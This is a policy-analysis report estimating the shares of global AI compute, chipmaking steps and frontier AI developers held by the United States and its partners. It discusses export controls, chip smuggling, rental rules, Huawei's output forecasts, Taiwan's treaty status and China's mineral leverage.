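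Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world's total and more than four times what all Chinese companies own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together increased their share of the total from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates ownership by dividing its estimates of chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and its own research on large data centres.

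American companies own more than 71 percent, because that figure leaves out firms such as CoreWeave and xAI. Epoch's smuggling report puts xAI's share of the world's compute at roughly 3 percent at the time, which brings the American share to at least 74 percent. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips and the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

All these estimates have wide margins of error. For example, Epoch's range for Google's own chips is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. Shares are somewhat more reliable than amounts because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, an error in the total number of Nvidia chips affects every buyer's figure together. Huawei's chips may also run slower than their rated speed, in which case China's effective share is lower than these figures suggest.

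### Rankings that count planned data centres

Some rankings by AI compute put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China. In one from the chart site Voronoi (2025), the top three are the United States with 39.6 million H100 equivalents, the Emirates with more than 23 million and Saudi Arabia with more than 7 million.

These figures can't represent working chips. The American figure alone is about twice what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. The ranking lists the Emirates as having only about 188,000 chips, each of which would have to be as powerful as 120 H100s, while the cluster data counts a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation as about two and a half H100s.

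The totals match data centres that have not been built yet. Epoch AI lists the second phase of an Abu Dhabi campus, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100e, and another Emirati project, planned for 2029, at 2.5 million. Together they account for nearly all of the 23 million, but Epoch describes the smaller project as part of the larger one, so the ranking may have counted it twice. Three planned Saudi projects add up to 7.1 million. Epoch marks these entries as very rough guesses based on announced electricity supply. The entries include no chip counts, which would explain why the ranking shows so few chips for so much computing power.

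The Emirates may not hold a large share of the world's compute even if they complete the campus on time. If the world's stock doubled every year from its mid-2026 level of about 31 million H100e, it would reach about 500 million by mid-2030, and 20 million H100e would be 4 percent of that.

### Which states are US-aligned

No treaty defines the group, so this section uses four lists, from the narrowest to the widest. The narrowest is the United States alone.

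The next group is the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, three Middle Eastern states (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and four Asian ones (India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign a week later. If they did, thirteen states have signed.

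All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Seven states, including the United States, signed its founding declaration in December 2025, as AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* reports. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined later, and the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece followed in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). It is unclear whether the EU's membership should mean counting the compute of all 27 member states or only of those that joined separately.

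The widest list is the 35 signatories of a supply-chain statement from June 2026.

| List | Share of the world's compute by location |
|---|---|
| United States | 72% |
| Ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration | More than 72%, at most about 88% |
| All Pax Silica members | At least as much as the ten, at most about 88% |
| 35 signatories of the June 2026 statement | Between 72% and 90% |

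Epoch publishes separate shares only for the United States and China, so the American figure is an estimate and the others are upper limits. If China has 10 percent, no list without it can exceed 90 percent. The limit for the middle two lists is slightly lower because they also leave out Malaysia and Indonesia, where sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million H100e, or 1 to 2 percent of the world's stock, between January and October 2026.

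If the United States' nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration held half of the AI compute outside the United States and China, the ten signatories would hold 81 percent of the world's total. The partners may well hold less than half. In the May 2025 cluster data, Germany, Japan and France all played marginal roles, and all countries other than the United States and China together had only about 10 percent.

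The result is similar if chips are counted by their owner's country. American companies own at least 74 percent, and Chinese companies own 8 or 9 percent, including smuggled chips, so the share for every list of US-aligned states is between 74 and 92 percent.

None of this compute is under an agreement to limit AI. The San Francisco Declaration is about protecting technology and infrastructure, and sets up working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains and security. AsiaOne describes the founding declaration of Pax Silica as non-binding. Neither declaration commits its signatories to cap training runs or allow inspections of their data centres. The lists show which governments already cooperate on AI hardware, and the percentages show how much an agreement could cover if all of them joined.

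Some of these governments might not join an international AI agreement. The declaration commits them to promoting innovation, and a government that signed it to get better access to chips may not want to limit how chips are used. Building on this group could also make it harder to bring in China. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI (VOA, 2026).

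### The share without the United States

Without the United States, the nine other signatories would host at most about 16 percent of the world's compute. Adding every other country, including China, would bring the total to only 28 percent.

China has about 36 percent of those other countries' compute by the customs estimate and 60 percent by the cluster data, so it isn't clear whether America's partners together have more compute than China. The other countries' 28 percent share of the world's stock was about 8.7 million H100e in mid-2026. By the customs estimate, about 3.1 million of that was in China and 5.6 million was in the rest of those countries.

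The partners may also have less control over their compute than its location suggests. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. In the mixed arrangement for the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 builds the site and operates it with several American companies. A host government can regulate such a site, but it may need American companies to keep the site running and American permission to replace the chips.

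### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. Including smuggled chips raises Chinese companies' share from the just over 5 percent they own legally to between 8 and 9 percent. Epoch's range for smuggled compute is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so the total could be from about 7 to 13 percent.

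Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first collected indictments and press reports about chips that had left the legitimate market, which added up to almost 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It also raised the total, assuming that journalists and investigators detect only about a quarter of the trade. The result was 530,000 H100e.

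It also made an estimate from the Chinese black market, multiplying the number of sellers by what each probably sold and adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

Some of the same chips and news reports appear in both methods, so their agreement is weaker support for the estimate. Epoch's detection rate is also largely a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true figure is near the bottom of the range if investigators catch 80 percent of smuggling and near the top if they catch 10 percent.

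Smuggling takes chips out of some other country's total. Much of the known smuggling passes through Southeast Asia, so it probably reduces the shares of America's partners and their neighbours more than the US share.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of such chips to any country if they were for a company based in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not clearly prohibit renting the chips to one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

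ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100e abroad in November 2026, roughly a fifth of the compute available to them, which implies a total of about 6 million. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year after mid-2026, it had reached about 44 million by November. China's share would then be about 14 percent if compute rented abroad is included and 11 percent if it is not, which is close to the customs estimate.

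These figures are uncertain, and ChinaTalk calls its own illustrative. In April, before it changed its model, it put the rented portion at more than a third. A separate calculation gave weak support to its April estimate of 2.8 million H100e in total. ChinaTalk added up the work that China's AI industry does and concluded that it needed at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

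Rented chips matter more for frontier training than their number suggests, because they tend to be in larger clusters than the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that Chinese developers trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

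#### The November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department has now restricted such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the rule to 15 November, and other law firms date it a day or more later. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also applies to several other countries, including any under an American arms embargo.

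The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, which would need about fifty years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work, and also covers renting through an intermediary. Chips already abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Suppliers are expected to find out who a data centre's customers are and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant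 Computing Power* (2026).

If the rule worked perfectly and Chinese companies found no replacement, their share by user would fall from about 14 to 11 percent. ChinaTalk estimates that every tenth of the rented compute that it stops would delay China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. There are several reasons to expect it to stop less than all of it:

- Data centres in the United States are not covered, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia.
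- The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
- The Commerce Department will decide on licences case by case, without published criteria, and may not enforce the rule strictly.
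- It may lack the legal power to regulate rentals. WilmerHale points out that the department used to say its export rules did not cover them, and that it had asked Congress for a new law.

The rule is the closest existing precedent for an international agreement that assigns compute by user. It also suggests that the United States can influence more compute than it hosts or owns, since it claims authority over American-controlled chips wherever they are. But the United States does not treat its partners as fully reliable. In the same week that Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the rule made a licence mandatory for shipping advanced AI chips to five countries: Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

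### Sales that Washington permits

Some American chips reach China legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, and Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, that bought them only about 220,000 H100e. Per unit of computing power, the H20 cost more than four times the manufacturer's price for the chips in the Supermicro case, which helps explain why smuggling is profitable. The United States relaxed the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

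The next question was whether to allow exports of the more powerful H200, which Nvidia was preparing to ship in April 2026. The US rule requires that such exports not divert supply from American customers, but it includes no test for this. IFP proposes counting a sale as diversion if it delays American orders by using up stock or takes factory capacity that would otherwise produce comparable or better chips for American customers.

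ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, a House of Representatives disclosure revealed in November 2026. The Commerce Department returned all the applications without acting on them. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so approval would have added roughly 2.5 percentage points to China's share by owner and by user, but it would not have changed China's share by location.

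## Share of chipmaking held by US-aligned states

The United States and its partners have a larger share of chipmaking than of installed compute. In 2026 Chinese companies will probably design and make less than 5 percent of the world's new AI computing power. But no state carries out every step of chipmaking alone, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, has not signed the San Francisco Declaration.

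### The chain, step by step

American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 5.9 million in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million weaker chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch assumes Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the AI compute China produces, so all Chinese designers together would produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. That is under 5 percent of the combined Chinese and Nvidia total, and the share is lower still when Google, Amazon and AMD chips are included.

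SMIC, TSMC's Chinese counterpart, has no EUV machines and prints chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put SMIC's yield, the usable share of the chips on a wafer, at about 40 percent, half the usual 80. With half the density and half the yield, SMIC gets roughly a quarter as many working transistors from each wafer.

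The main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean (SK Hynix and Samsung) and American (Micron). Epoch assumes that Nvidia buys 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and estimates that this is 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers. Including what those suppliers sell to other Chinese chip designers, China makes about 1 percent of the world total. The same calculation for 2028 gives about 6 percent.

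TSMC also leads in packaging, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats TSMC's packaging lines as one of three inputs that can limit the supply of AI chips, along with HBM and TSMC's advanced wafers. Packaging is China's strongest step in chipmaking. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged other companies' chips for decades, and export controls don't cover most of the machines they need to stack pieces of silicon.

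Besides ASML, the leading toolmakers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

| Step | Leading companies | Share held outside China | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (United States) | Over 95% of new computing power in 2026 | Huawei, then Cambricon and others |
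| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips | SMIC, at half of TSMC's density |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | About 99% in 2026 | CXMT is starting production |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most leading AI chips | Large and experienced industry |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All EUV machines | DUV machines, mostly from ASML |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Just under three-quarters of all chipmaking tools sold in China | Local firms sell the rest |

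How much of this chipmaking counts as US-aligned depends on which states are listed. The ten signatories that Tulsa Today names include neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, so they have most of the design and memory but make no EUV machines, and their only fabrication is what TSMC and others do in the US or partner countries. The wider Pax Silica group includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan. TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports that Taiwan attended the group's June 2026 summit as a non-signatory.

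### Which states could cut off an outsider

Anyone outside a coalition needs every step of the supply chain to make chips, so the coalition can stop them by denying access to a single step, as long as it includes every supplier at that step.

The United States could stop its own chip designers from selling to outsiders, and has largely done so with China. But an outsider can design its own chips and order them from TSMC. Huawei did this through other companies. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

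Taiwan could cut off nearly all leading chips at once by barring TSMC from taking orders from customers outside the agreement. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories and might eventually take over some of those orders, so a lasting embargo on finished chips needs South Korea and the United States as well as Taiwan. All the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are also based in these three.

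The coalition would also need the Netherlands and Japan, which supply chipmaking tools, to keep outsiders from building a modern chip industry. When the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, Chinese manufacturers turned to DUV machines, which the government had not yet restricted. They spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

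The United States may try to act without the consent of the other four. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give toolmaking countries a deadline to adopt American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. IO+ reports that the deadline is 150 days, while Hindustan Times reports eight months. If a country missed the deadline, the Commerce Department could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. ASML got 19 percent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026, and Tokyo Electron got an even larger share, so a coalition may have to compensate toolmakers if it wants their willing cooperation.

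### Forecasts of Huawei's output

In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, or 6 percent at the top of its range. Epoch based the forecast on Huawei's supply of memory chips, the component Huawei finds hardest to get. The last column below converts Epoch's chip counts into computing power using each chip's rated speed.

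| Source of the memory | Huawei chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its longer forecast counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. In that forecast, Huawei's output is about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and stays at around 1 percent through 2028. By 2028 Huawei would make about 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

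The forecast depends on how fast CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, expands. Epoch takes its figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to raise its monthly wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of this memory at first and 65 percent by 2028, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. It adds a tenth as much from a smaller supplier, XMC.

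One percent is a low estimate of what China could produce without foreign memory, because it leaves out the slower Chinese memory in the first row of the table. With that memory included, Chinese suppliers could support about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. Chips with the slower memory are best at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data moved. Huawei's published plans to 2029 do not rely on slower memory for later models.

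McGuire reached similar percentages in December 2025. In his central case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, but the computing power it produces falls from under 3 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent over that period. In his aggressive case, he doubled Huawei's output in each year, which gives 5 percent in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire was arguing against a decision to sell more powerful American chips to China, and low estimates of Huawei's output support that argument.

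The aggressive case proved more accurate for 2025. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made that many. But Huawei relied largely on TSMC's silicon and Korean memory, so the unexpectedly high output reflects stockpiling and smuggling more than the capacity of Chinese factories.

### Evidence of faster Chinese progress

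The best evidence comes from memory chips. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that SK Hynix and Samsung started selling in 2024, as The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* puts CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and adds that CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation in tests. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

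CXMT has room to grow. It earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is already the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and those it is building or planning could take the total past 600,000. Matching SK Hynix's yield would nearly triple the HBM it gets from each wafer. However, Epoch's forecast already includes rapid expansion and better yields, so CXMT would have to progress even faster to exceed it.

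A disagreement about the memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the company's production in 2026, matters more for the forecast. Epoch thinks the chip does not use HBM, because it moves data at half the speed of its predecessor and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor. Tom's Hardware says that a card built on the same chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM designed by Huawei, and that Huawei does not name the manufacturer. If Tom's Hardware is right and the memory is made in China, Huawei would have more than four times as much domestic HBM in 750,000 of these chips as Epoch assumes it has in total.

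Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV lithography machines since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of sales in China from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by the end of 2025, though it had not yet made a working chip. Epoch doubts that China will produce advanced lithography machines before 2030.

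The estimated speed gap between the best Western and Chinese chips has grown within about a year. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. Epoch's 2026 forecast puts the gap at nearly seven times, rising to 17.5 times in 2027. Part of the difference comes from comparing speeds in 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, but part of it is real, because Huawei's new chip has less silicon than the old one. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area.

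Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking layers of circuits. Its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area, but Huawei does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030. AI chips are much larger, so defects ruin more of them, and each stack needs two working pieces of silicon. Epoch calculates that if 70 percent of pieces the size of a phone chip work, only 12 percent of pieces the size of a large AI chip would.

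Epoch also tested an optimistic case for China in 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. China would still be far behind, but its annual output would be almost as much as all the AI compute the world had bought by the end of 2025.

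### New chips and chips already sold

Controlling production doesn't affect chips already sold, so outsiders' stock can keep growing even as their share falls. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and the total grows 2.5-fold a year. Outsiders start with 10 percent and get 3 percent of new chips, including any they make themselves.

| | World stock | New chips that year | Outsiders receive | Outsiders hold | Their share |
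|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million | – | – | 2 million | 10% |
| After one year | 50 million | 30 million | 0.9 million | 2.9 million | 5.8% |
| After two years | 125 million | 75 million | 2.25 million | 5.2 million | 4.1% |

China might supply close to three percent by itself, since the 1.1 million H100e its designers will make in 2026 would be 3.7 percent of the first year's new chips.

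The coalition is doing well at staying ahead of the outsiders, but it is poorly placed to prevent a forbidden training run, and its position gets worse over time. Under the Institute for Progress estimate used earlier, and without distillation, its lead grows from about 10 months to 13 and then 15. However, the outsiders could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week with their first 2 million H100e, and in less than three days two years later.

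A complete embargo that also stopped outsiders from making chips would reduce their share to 1.6 percent after two years, but they would still have their 2 million H100e, fifty times the 40,000 needed to finish such a run in a year. To reduce that stock, the coalition would need to get outsiders to join and accept inspections, or wait for the chips to wear out.

The outsiders' share falls only because the coalition keeps building. If coalition members agreed to stop at 18 million H100e while the outsiders added 1.1 million a year, the outside share would rise from 10 percent to 15 percent after one year and 19 percent after two. A coalition that limits its own building therefore benefits much less from controlling production than one that is racing.

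Chipmaking tools also accumulate, but a coalition keeps some control over the ones it has sold because they need spare parts, software updates and skilled maintenance. The MATCH Act would end servicing of ASML's advanced machines in China. Critics say Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and copy them, and a lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff to help.

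Advance notice weakens any control on production. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before American restrictions on it took effect, and Huawei was still building chips with them in 2026. A treaty that takes years to enter into force would give countries outside it far longer to stockpile, unless its members restricted sales from the day they signed.

### How to bind Taiwan

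Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it has not had a seat at the United Nations since 1971. It therefore can't ratify a treaty whose records the UN keeps. If such a treaty required ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's advanced chip fabrication, it could not enter into force, because the states able to ratify it hold less than that share.

Earlier agreements have solved this problem by admitting members that are not states. The World Trade Organization admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined as one in January 2002, a few weeks after China. A convention on tuna fishing in the western Pacific, signed in 2000, lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules in writing. Taiwan did so, and sits on the fisheries commission with China under the name Chinese Taipei. An AI agreement could have a similar category for chipmaking economies and count their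 production towards the threshold for entry into force.

The nearest precedent for inspections is in nuclear power. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency's inspectors have continued to visit Taiwanese reactors under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States. American pressure mattered at least as much as the agreement. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that it suspected was part of a weapons programme. Washington could do this because Taiwan depended on the United States for fuel and protection. TSMC's dependence on American tools and customers would give Washington similar influence over chips.

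Taiwan can also follow an agreement without joining it. It phased out ozone-depleting substances under its own laws to avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its export-control list. Domestic law is quick and avoids the question of diplomatic recognition, but a later government could repeal it without breaking any promise to the coalition.

If China were a member, the fisheries and trade wording would probably be the most it could accept. If China stayed out, the coalition could offer Taiwan a more prominent role. But Beijing might then treat the agreement as a challenge over Taiwan's status as well as a restriction on China's AI industry.

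### China's counter-leverage

China dominates a different supply chain, refining more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These metals go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and precision machinery. China also restricts gallium and germanium, which semiconductor makers use.

China has already used its mineral exports as leverage in disputes over chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers took as retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The United States claims similar authority over foreign products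 made with American technology.

China suspended the October measures after Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, and has since extended the suspension only to 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports a similar extension, to 27 January, for the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The seven-element licensing system and a ban on exports for American military use remain in force. Because the extensions are short, China could reimpose the wider controls within weeks if the United States tightened its own.

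This makes an embargo more harmful to the states that impose it, so the threat of one is less credible. It also gives each supplier a reason to leave the embargo to others, because China can punish one country at a time. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then have to break either American or Chinese law.

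Material controls, like chip controls, push customers to find other suppliers. Refining rare earths is dirty and unprofitable at low prices, but it is much easier than building an EUV machine, so China's leverage may fade sooner than ASML's. Until then, China can do damage faster, because a magnet factory without dysprosium may have to stop within months, while a country without new AI chips can keep using the ones it has. A coalition planning a chip embargo would therefore do better to stockpile these materials and build refineries outside China before announcing it.

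## Share of frontier developers based in US-aligned states

In early August 2026, every AI developer within three months of the world's best model was American. Half of the developers within six months were Chinese, and no company from any other country was within a year. The US-aligned share of frontier developers therefore depends heavily on how far behind a company can be and still count as frontier, and hardly at all on which US partners are counted as aligned.

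### How far behind each developer is

Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The world's best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer whose best model scores 7 points below the leader is about six months behind. The table uses this rate to convert score gaps into months for models released by 2 August 2026.

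| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.0 |
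| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17.1 |

Counting the developers inside each cut-off gives:

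| Cut-off | Frontier developers | In US-aligned states | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Three months | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Six months | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Twelve months | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The shares are the same for the United States alone as for any wider list that adds its partners. Google DeepMind is based in London, but counting it as British would not change the share for a list that includes the United Kingdom. Whether Mistral counts as US-aligned depends on the list, but it is too far behind the frontier to affect these figures.

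The six-month figure is the least reliable. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 2.4 to 6.6 months behind Claude Fable 5's central score. The intervals for Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI also include six months. Depending on which of these six developers are actually within six months, the US-aligned share could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

The US-aligned share can also change quickly. On 15 July the best Chinese model was nearly eight months behind, so both developers inside the six-month cut-off were American. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day and Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max on 2 August. These two releases halved the share in less than three weeks. It may have risen again since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.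 If the best of them did, every developer within six months would again be American.

The method of converting scores into months matters less. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes comparing a lagging model with the next-best model above it, the next one below it, or a trend line, and prefers the trend line. If we instead count the months since another company first released a better model, Moonshot and Alibaba are both 4.9 months behind. The counts change only because MiniMax, at 11.8 months, falls within the twelve-month cutoff, which lowers the US-aligned share at that cutoff to six of eleven developers, or 55 percent.

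### What the lag estimates measure

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar recent figure of 6.5 months.

Epoch AI's shorter estimate of four months, from May 2026, is for open-weight models. That is not quite the same as China's lag, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an online service. The average gap was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year, so the same scores can give very different estimates in months.

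Government testers in Britain and the United States have made their own comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only the skills needed to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

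AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. It also doubts that they predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill made in April 2026 by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The model that GLM-5.2 had caught up with dates from February, before those jumps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of skills, covering cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's overall ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, whereas AISI put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks.

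The gap between two models can almost disappear on some tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7 percent, so close to the maximum that the test barely separated them. On a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent against 81 percent for GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 42 percent against 78 percent.

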